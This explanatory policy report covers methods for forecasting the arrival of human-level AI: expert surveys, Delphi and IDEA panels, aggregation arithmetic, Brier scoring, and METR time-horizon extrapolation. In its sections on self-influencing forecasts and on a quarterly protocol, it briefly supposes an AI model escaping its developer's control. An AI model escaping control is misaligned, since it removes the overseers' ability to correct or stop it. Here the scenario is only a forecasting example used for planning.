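AI can read far more documents than ten people can, and many foresight specialists already use it. The OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 of them in 55 countries in mid-2025 and published the results in the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two-thirds used AI in their foresight work, and 60 percent of those users, or about four in ten of everyone surveyed, used it for horizon scanning.

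Users most often cited saving time as a benefit, though one description of basic use put the gain at only 10 to 15 percent, with careful checking still necessary. Their most common complaint was that AI produced unreliable, shallow or unoriginal material. They also complained that they could not see where an answer came from, and that AI relied too much on English-language, Western and historical sources. The World Economic Forum adds that AI systems struggle to identify unknown or unlikely signals. This is a serious weakness, because those signals are the most important ones for a horizon scan to find.

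The survey collected practitioners' opinions and did not test whether scans with AI find more. The respondents came from foresight networks, so they may not represent the field. AI systems have improved since mid-2025, so a survey taken now might find fewer complaints about quality.

Better AI would not remove every difficulty. An automated search covers only material that is online and that the system can open. Wintle and colleagues point out that most such searches also rely on keywords, but a new ability may not have a name yet. Government scanners often cannot put confidential documents into a commercial AI system. A body that monitors AI may also be using a system from a company whose progress it is trying to judge.

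It makes sense for AI to collect, translate and group documents, and for people to read the originals and decide what matters. Some people should also search without AI, so the body can estimate how much it is missing. Suppose people find 40 relevant items in a month, AI finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70. The AI found 20 of the people's 40 items, or half. If it finds half of all relevant items, there are 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 in total, and the body has missed about 30. The number missed is probably higher, because people and AI tend to miss the same things, such as results a company has kept secret.

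### How scans go wrong

Noise is the easiest failure to spot. The number of entries rises, but many describe the same product launch and few survive the first vote. If the survival rate stays below 10 percent for several months, the organisers should merge duplicates and remind scanners of the question. But they shouldn't discourage odd entries. The toolkit tells scanners to include ideas that may seem irrelevant at first, and a scan in which nearly every entry survives probably contains only safe suggestions.

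Scanners can also rely too much on familiar sources. Wintle and colleagues found that participants drift towards well-known topics even when asked to find new ones. The organisers can detect this by counting entries by source, country and subject. If 45 of 60 entries come from the announcements of three American companies, the scanners are mostly reading publicity. The organisers can give each scanner a different set of sources and change the sets every few months.

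Sometimes a scan finds an important sign but nobody acts on it, and the same item appears in report after report with no official assigned to it. Wintle and colleagues think this risk may be higher when researchers produce a scan that no policymaker asked for. The *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found a similar problem in research, where some questions that people saw as highly relevant had received relatively little attention a decade later. Each published item needs a named official who decides by a set deadline whether to investigate it, keep watching it or drop it.

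A yearly scan goes out of date as quickly as a yearly commission report. The conservation panel met in September 2025 and published its results in December, so a development in October 2025 may not appear in a published scan until December 2026. That delay may be acceptable for conservation topics such as soil fungi, but developers release new AI models every month. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says scanning works best as an open-ended activity.

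A small team could manage a faster cycle. Ten scanners each writing one entry a week would produce about 43 a month. If a fifth survived a monthly online vote, the team would have about 26 items after three months, which a quarterly workshop could cut to 15. Once a year, the team would check what had become of its old items, including those it rejected. The team also needs permission to alert the responsible official to an urgent sign the same day, without waiting for a vote or workshop.

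## Collecting judgements from experts and forecasters

A horizon scan can show officials that AI systems are getting better at remembering things, but not how likely AI is to reach human level by 2030. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from records of past floods, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to count, so a planning body has to ask people for their judgement. It can survey thousands of researchers, question a small panel several times a year, or use the dates that volunteers post on forecasting websites. The answers differ by decades, partly because each group answers a different question.

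### Large surveys

AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers since 2016. For the latest edition, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading conferences or journals in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied, about 10 percent, and that the organisers analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people they had invited by mistake. These replies produced the 2042 date for machines that can do every task, five years earlier than the previous edition's. The replies date from December 2024, so the 2042 date reflects researchers' views from about two years ago.

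When most people don't reply to a survey, those who do may hold unusual views. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes how it tried to prevent this in its 2023 survey, which had a 15 percent response rate. It paid respondents about $50 each, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that the invitation would not especially attract people worried about AI. It also compared the backgrounds of those who replied and those who didn't. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and expected human-level AI sooner, so the published date may be slightly too late. This comparison cannot show whether people with the same background but different opinions replied at different rates.

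The form of the question affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks half its respondents to name the years by which the chance of human-level AI will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. It gives the other half three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asks for the chance within each. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast chance reached 50 percent after 17 years among respondents asked for years and after 34 years among those asked for probabilities.

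*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same problem in the raw answers. People asked when the chance would reach 50 percent gave a median of 20 years, but people asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of only 30 percent. AI Impacts had assigned them to the two groups at random, so the groups probably held much the same beliefs. A government should use both forms and publish both results, because otherwise whoever writes the question can move the date by many years.

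The 2047 median also leaves out most of what the researchers think. In 2023 they gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027, which matters more to a security agency than the median does. Adamczewski combined the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations, and recommends reporting both a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Even these figures don't show how much respondents disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1 percent chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent.

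Survey dates haven't moved steadily closer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 2012–2013 survey in which the median expert put the date for an even chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey the date was 2061, and in the latest it is back in the 2040s. The comparison is rough because the 2012–2013 survey set a lower standard for human-level AI and asked different people, but officials should not treat the recent five-year shift as a steady trend.

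### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

A survey collects opinions that people may have formed in a few minutes. The Delphi technique, which conservation scientists use for their yearly scan, uses anonymous rounds to let people correct mistakes without having to defer to the most senior person in the room.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran three such rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI, but not about when AGI would arrive. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts judged each risk twice, first assuming that present trends continue and then assuming cost-effective precautions. This format suits governments because the difference between the two judgements is more useful to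 them than either judgement alone. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the first case and five in the second.

The researchers warn against adding the probabilities, because the risks overlap. The sum for those 18 risks would be more than 180 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi that suits smaller groups. Its name stands for the four steps:

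1. **Investigate.** Participants study the question and make a first estimate.
2. **Discuss.** They compare their reasons and evidence.
3. **Estimate.** Each person makes a final estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour IDEA workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organisers asked how likely it was that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They told participants to assume that someone in the United States would build such a system by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

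The organisers gave participants data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the past AI developments, so a forecaster's starting point depended heavily on which group seemed most similar to advanced AI.

The average answer was 34 percent, with forecasters averaging 28 percent and policy experts 40 percent. The average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. The discussion barely changed anyone's estimate, perhaps because three hours was too short or because the participants already knew the main arguments. The written reasons were still useful, because they showed what might change the answer, such as a military threat from China or a lack of money in Congress.

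The organisers preferred IDEA to Delphi because, they said, Delphi requires experts to reach a consensus. But the Delphi study on AI risks kept the experts' disagreements. A government can use either method as long as it never asks people to agree on a number.

### Panels, platforms and modelling teams

Surveys and workshops usually collect judgements only once. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, questions the same panel repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

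In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming arrival before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

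Reports often leave out the condition that AGI arrives at all. If the experts' median estimates are an 80 percent chance of AGI this century and, provided it comes, a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent. This is approximate because the two medians may come from different people, but the date by which the experts see an even chance overall must be somewhat later than 2050.

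The institute has also had trouble with wording. In an earlier round it asked panellists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. It first reported the answer for rapid progress as a 23 percent probability. *Introducing LEAP* records that, after criticism, the institute corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose that description. The two claims differ because a panellist who felt certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid.

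Open platforms let anyone make a forecast and update it at any time. On Metaculus, one of the largest, volunteers predict when AI will pass particular tests. Its looser AGI question is about when a single system will be able to do several tasks, including taking a school mathematics exam and playing an old video game. The stricter one also requires a robot to assemble a model car. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for the looser question and October 2032 for the stricter one, each with about 1,800 forecasters or more.

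Sarma and colleagues described Metaculus dates as about five years away from 2025, down from 50 years. The stricter date has since moved roughly two years later. Sarma and colleagues also argued that agreement among separate methods strengthened the evidence for earlier dates, but by mid-2026 the methods no longer all agreed.

Small modelling teams write down their assumptions and calculate a date from them. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says the team's dates became slightly earlier and its evidence improved. Such a model is easy to criticise because readers can change an assumption and see what happens. But it reflects the judgement of a few people who work closely together, and replacing software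 engineers is a narrower event than AGI.

| Who answered | When they answered | The event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
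| The institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes a set of mental tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotics task | October 2032 |

An official should not average this column. The rows describe different events, and someone could consistently believe nearly all of them.

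### Combining five answers

Suppose a planning body asks five people for the chance that one AI system will meet the government's definition of AGI by 2030. They answer 5, 10, 30, 50 and 80 percent. There are three common ways to combine these answers.

The mean is (5 + 10 + 30 + 50 + 80) ÷ 5 = 35 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 30 percent.

The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps to calculate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 80 percent becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The five odds are about 0.053, 0.111, 0.429, 1 and 4. Their product is about 0.010, and the fifth root of that is about 0.398. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, and 0.398 ÷ 1.398 is about 28 percent.

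These results look similar, but they react very differently if the most sceptical person says 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent.

| Method | Original answers | With 0.1% in place of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 35% | 34% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 28% | 15% |

The mean hardly changes when the sceptic's estimate falls from one in 20 to one in 1,000, so a planner who sees only the mean would not know that somebody had a strong reason for doubt. The median does not change at all. It would also stay at 30 percent if the two highest answers rose to 95 and 99 percent, so a planner who sees only the median could miss a serious warning from two of the five people.

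The geometric mean of odds falls by almost half because the method does not discount the sceptic's confidence. The drop is justified only if the sceptic has good evidence and is not overconfident. A single answer of zero would reduce the combined forecast to zero. This is why Adamczewski could not use the method on the AI Impacts data, where many respondents' fitted curves were practically at 0 or 100 percent at almost every date.

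A planner can't tell from any of the three numbers that the group is split. If five people all said 30 percent, every method would give a combined forecast of 30 percent, but a planner should treat that group differently from a split one. When the answers range from 5 to 80 percent, the most useful next step is to ask the people at each end what they think the others have missed. The body should choose its method before it sees the answers, and publish every answer beside the result.

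### Scoring a forecast

A *Brier score* measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better.

Suppose the five people gave the same answers to a short question, such as whether a public tester would find an AI system with human-level memory by 30 June, and that date has passed.

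| Forecast | Score if it happened | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the event happened, the person who said 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, the best of the five. That score is weak evidence of skill, because even if the true chance had been 30 percent, the same person would have come first three times in ten. Officials need dozens of resolved questions before they can separate skill from luck.

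Governments also need to compare forecasters on the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives average scores from one set of questions in October 2025, where lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the AI model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

### How past forecasts turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI for decades. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive. Over a third gave a date roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts. A date about 20 years away is close enough to attract interest but far enough away that few people will check it. The latest AI Impacts date was about 18 years away when researchers gave it, which is within the same range. That is a reason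 for caution, though the date could still be correct.

More recent forecasts about specific tests have instead often underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests. They expected the best system to score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored about 50 percent. They did overestimate how well image-recognition systems would resist deliberate attempts to fool them. When Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts in 2023, the superforecasters again did worse than AI specialists.

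In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares predictions with the progress made in the 18 months up to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. He has written about early AGI for years and chose which forecasts to examine, but he counts his own among those that underestimated progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute similarly says that recent test results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

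When AI passes a test sooner than experts expected, it doesn't follow that the last and hardest abilities will also come sooner, so this isn't a good reason to move every expert's AGI date a few years earlier. Experts have also made forecasts that were too early. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks that researchers had dated in both 2016 and 2023, and the expected date had moved later for 15 of them. Officials should widen the range of dates they prepare for in both directions, and take particular care not to dismiss the early ones.

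### What a good record can show

The best evidence that some people forecast well comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers predicted events such as elections, wars and treaties. A team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won, partly by identifying the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters and having them work together. These were the first superforecasters, and most stayed accurate over several years, so they weren't simply lucky.

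Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters were as reliable at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 2042 is more than 5,000 days away, and nobody has shown that this large advantage lasts that long.

A good record on short-term questions shows that a forecaster looks for evidence, changes their mind by sensible amounts and gives well-calibrated probabilities, so that events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. These skills should help with forecasting AGI, but a good record doesn't show that the forecaster understands how AI develops. Superforecasters predicted AI test results poorly, which suggests that many did not. No one can build up a record on AGI itself, because it will arrive at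 most once under a given definition. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who correctly predicted AI's technical progress have done much worse at predicting politics and culture. A forecaster may therefore be worth trusting on when a system will pass a memory test, but be no better than others at predicting how parliament will respond.

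Governments can now buy short-range forecasts cheaply from AI systems. In September 2026, an AI won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse, so a planning body should choose a few systems with good records instead of pooling every system it can find. On questions about 2042, AI forecasters face the same limits as people.

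### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

A small change in who takes part in a survey can change the result. In Cybernews's October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 22.3 percent thought AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five, according to Playtech. Together, these groups make up about two-thirds of those polled, while the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is 2050. The difference comes partly from Cybernews's looser definition of AGI, but the institute also chose its panel differently. More than half of the Cybernews group also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and the timing of breakthroughs is especially hard to predict.

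Staff at leading AI companies have seen models that nobody else has. Surveys tend to miss these staff, because AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers and these companies now publish fewer. Simply interviewing more of them wouldn't solve the problem, because interview samples can also be skewed. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews with current and former company researchers. The organisers found the researchers through their own contacts, and admit that safety staff are over-represented.

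Company staff may also gain from what they predict. Predicting an early date can attract investors and recruits, and many employees own shares. Other staff may play down progress to avoid regulation. Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher who took part in the series, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her candour helps, but officials still have to judge how much to discount her forecast.

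A planning body should include AI company staff among the experts it consults, require them to declare their financial interests, and publish their answers separately. If the staff move their forecasts for human-level AI two years earlier and independent researchers do not, the body can ask what the staff have seen. The companies may refuse to answer, but officials will still know what to request from a testing institute.

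### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AGI can affect what it predicts, because investors, companies and governments act on it. If a respected panel says that AGI is likely by 2030, money may move into AI research and bring the date closer. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns of a similar effect between countries, in which confident claims that America is about to start a government AI project lead others to start their own.

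A forecast can also prompt people to prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a panel gives a 40 percent chance that a model will escape its developer's control by 2028, and parliament responds by requiring better security. If no model escapes, the panel's forecast will get a worse Brier score than a forecast of 5 percent, though it may have been more useful. Judging the panel only by its scores would therefore discourage it from giving effective warnings.

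Officials can limit the harm from publishing forecasts without keeping them secret. They should collect every answer before publishing any, so that panellists don't copy one another, and record what the government did after each forecast. They should also publish the full range of answers with the reasons for them, since a single early date is easier to turn into a slogan or an argument for racing. If the forecasts were secret, outsiders could not check the panel's record.

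Asking what would happen under different policies deals with the problem more directly. Sarma and colleagues also recommend such questions as a way to get decision-makers, who have tended to neglect forecasts, to use them.

### A protocol for every quarter

A government could run the following routine with one or two officials and a panel of about 30. Ten members would be AI researchers, including a few from companies. Ten would have good records of forecasting near-term questions, and ten would know the services that AGI could affect, such as benefits, schools and the power grid. The government should keep most members from one quarter to the next, so that a change in the result reflects members changing their minds rather than turnover in the panel.

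The cost is modest. If each of the 30 members spends four hours a quarter at £100 an hour (invented figures), the panel costs 30 × 4 × £100 = £12,000 a quarter, or £48,000 a year, excluding staff costs.

The panel would answer about a dozen questions of three kinds.

| Kind of question | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range, with the same wording every time | What is the chance that one system will meet the government's standard in all ten domains by the end of 2030? | To see how opinion moves |
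| Short-range | What is the chance that public testers will find human-level memory in any system by 30 June 2027? | To score the panellists |
| Conditional on policy | What is the chance that a model will escape its developer's control by the end of 2028 if parliament requires testing before release, and if it does not? | To help ministers choose |

The conditional questions need the most care. Parliament is more likely to pass a testing law after a frightening incident, and the same incident may be a sign that more are coming. A panel could therefore give a 30 percent chance of an escape if the law passes and 20 percent if it does not. A minister might conclude that the law is dangerous, when the panel only meant that such laws tend to follow incidents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasting. One way to avoid it is to ask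 panellists to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the law passes, so that its passage is not evidence of how dangerous AI has become.

Only one forecast in each conditional pair can be scored, because parliament will either pass the law or not. For now, the body should rely on people rather than AI for conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

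A full round takes five weeks.

1. **Write the questions.** In the first week, officials name the evidence that will settle each question and the person who will judge it. They ask two or three outsiders to read the questions aloud and explain what they think each one means, as AI Impacts does.
2. **Collect private answers.** In the second week, each panellist gives a best estimate, a low and a high one, and a paragraph of reasons. For the long-range questions, a random half name years and the other half name probabilities.
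3. **Share and discuss.** In the third week, officials circulate the answers without names. The panel then meets for two hours and spends most of the time on the questions where answers differ most.
4. **Collect final answers.** In the fourth week, panellists answer again in private. Officials should not press anyone to move towards the middle.
5. **Publish.** In the fifth week, the body releases the combined forecast, every individual answer, the results for each group and the main reasons at both ends of the range.

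Officials score short-range questions as they resolve. After two years the panel might have answered 40 or 50 of them, enough to start giving more weight to members who do well on AI questions. The body should also publish the unweighted result, because skill at forecasting next year's test scores may not carry over to forecasts for 2040.

Ministers should get a single page that shows the range of answers beside the decisions it affects. Before each round, officials can ask departments what they would do if the answer to a question were 5 percent, and what if it were 80 percent. If the departments would do the same thing in both cases, the panel can drop that question and spend the time on one that might change a decision.

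## Extrapolating from measurements of AI systems

Forecasters rely on judgement, so a planning body needs something to check their answers against. It can measure what AI systems do now, work out how fast their scores are rising, and extend the trend until it reaches a target. The arithmetic is easy, but officials have to choose a growth rate and a target, and different reasonable choices give dates that are years apart.

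### How METR times a task

The best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

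Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the AI identifies which of four files is a shell script, a short program of typed commands. In an eight-hour task, it tries to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs four hours and another needs nine, the geometric mean is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. METR (2026) says it leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Counting them would make the tasks look longer.

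Some tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this is the case for 29 percent of 228 tasks. Long tasks are the most likely to lack human times. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

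Each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which p is 50 percent), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

In a March review of its own estimates, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures also imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, and therefore a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model completes about four in five one-hour tasks and two in five 24-hour tasks.

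A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems are usually much faster than people at tasks they can do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the model's chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

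### From a trend to a date

To turn a horizon into a date, a planner counts the doublings needed to reach the target and multiplies by the time each doubling takes.

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as their target, partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 12) = 3.8 doublings. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) = 7.4 doublings.

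METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found 129 days for the leading models since 2023, and Kwa and colleagues found 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025. The dates below are counted from early February 2026.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
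|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

First, the starting value can be wrong. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and when METR removed them, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimate by up to 35 percent, and correcting for errors in the task times might lower it by about 30 percent, though METR is very unsure of that figure. These reductions overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

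Even a large error in the starting point moves the date less than the choice of doubling time does. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes adds about 0.74 of a doubling. At 89 days per doubling, the projected date for a working month moves from January to March 2027, and at 207 days it moves from April to September 2028. Switching between those two doubling times moves the date by about 15 months.

The growth rate depends on which models and tasks METR includes. The doubling time is 196 days for its trend since 2019 and 131 days for its trend since 2023. When METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but the faster rate did not come entirely from faster progress.

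Nguyen and Fithian found another reason for caution when they re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the leading models got through this easy range in about two years. That may have made recent growth look faster than it was, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

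The trend may also change. Kwa and colleagues think that automating AI research could speed it up and that slower growth in computing power could slow it down. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, because they argue that AGI would be able to do tasks of any length. METR warns that there is very little evidence of how quickly doubling times would shrink. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing this assumption alone can move the arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

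The evidence so far supports the faster rates. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for a one-month horizon, with an 80 percent range from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Newer models have since exceeded the long-run trend, so even the slowest rate in the table now gives a date before mid-2028.

### Why a long horizon is not human-level breadth

An AI that reached either target might not meet a definition of AGI, because METR mostly tests software work. METR reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a model with a 12-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of about 7 to 18 minutes for such work. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Both comparisons use older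 models, so the gaps may have narrowed.

A 50 percent success rate is also too low for much government work. A benefits office could not let a system decide claims if half its decisions were wrong. If the 80 percent horizon grew at the same rate as the 50 percent one, it would reach a working month between November 2027 and February 2030, close to the range in which the 50 percent horizon would reach a working year. METR says some work needs at least 98 percent reliability, which it cannot measure with its current tasks.

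METR's tasks have unusually clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, although its scores on them improved at a similar rate. The people METR times are also new to the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A horizon is therefore a better guide to whether AI could replace a new contractor than to whether it could replace an experienced colleague.

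Month-long jobs usually involve other people too. An employee drafting a regulation for a month would ask lawyers for advice, receive comments from a minister and redo some parts. METR has no tasks in which the AI must keep working with a person, so nobody knows how much help a system with a one-month horizon would need.

### Capability indices and computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid relying on one set of tasks. It estimates each test's difficulty and each system's capability from the pattern of results. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index, unlike a time horizon, has no link to anything outside the tests, so its numbers are harder to interpret.

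GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch gives OpenAI's newer model 167. Another Epoch analysis that month put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate, the top score would reach 200 in early 2029. But nobody knows whether 200 would mean human-level breadth, so planners can use the index to see whether progress is speeding up, but not to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

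Training compute, the total computing power used to train a model, is easier to define. Sarma and colleagues report that it has grown four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. At fourfold a year, it would grow by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, in five years.

Researchers have found *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training compute rises. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error rate by 10 percent (an invented figure). A thousandfold increase would leave 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of the original errors. The calculation doesn't show which new abilities a model would gain. It also leaves out improvements from better training methods, which developers often keep secret.

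The most influential attempt to predict the date of AGI from compute was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model. Cotra used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to work out how much computing power it might take to train a comparable AI, then projected when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Analysts who later updated compute-based models with faster progress got dates around 2030.

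Critics mainly object that estimates of the brain's capacity differ by many powers of ten, and that Cotra assumes matching the brain's computing power would be enough to produce AGI. Small changes to the model's inputs can move its predicted date for AGI by decades. Planners can use the trend in compute to estimate how large future AI models may be, and how much electricity they may need, without accepting Cotra's comparison with the brain.

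### Measuring AI's share of AI research

If AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, progress may be faster than past trends suggest. Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a rapid gain in capability. They suggest that governments should reconsider plans that assume human-level AI will arrive late if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

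Anthropic used its own models to produce its estimate of 26 percent for August 2026, and outsiders cannot check it without the company's records.

The share also does not measure how much faster research is going. Suppose AI takes over 26 percent of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The work then takes 74 percent as long, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain is smaller if people have to spend extra time checking the AI's work, and it could be larger if AI also speeds up the work that people still lead.

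In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A government could not combine this with Anthropic's figure, because the companies count different things.

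### How measures wear out

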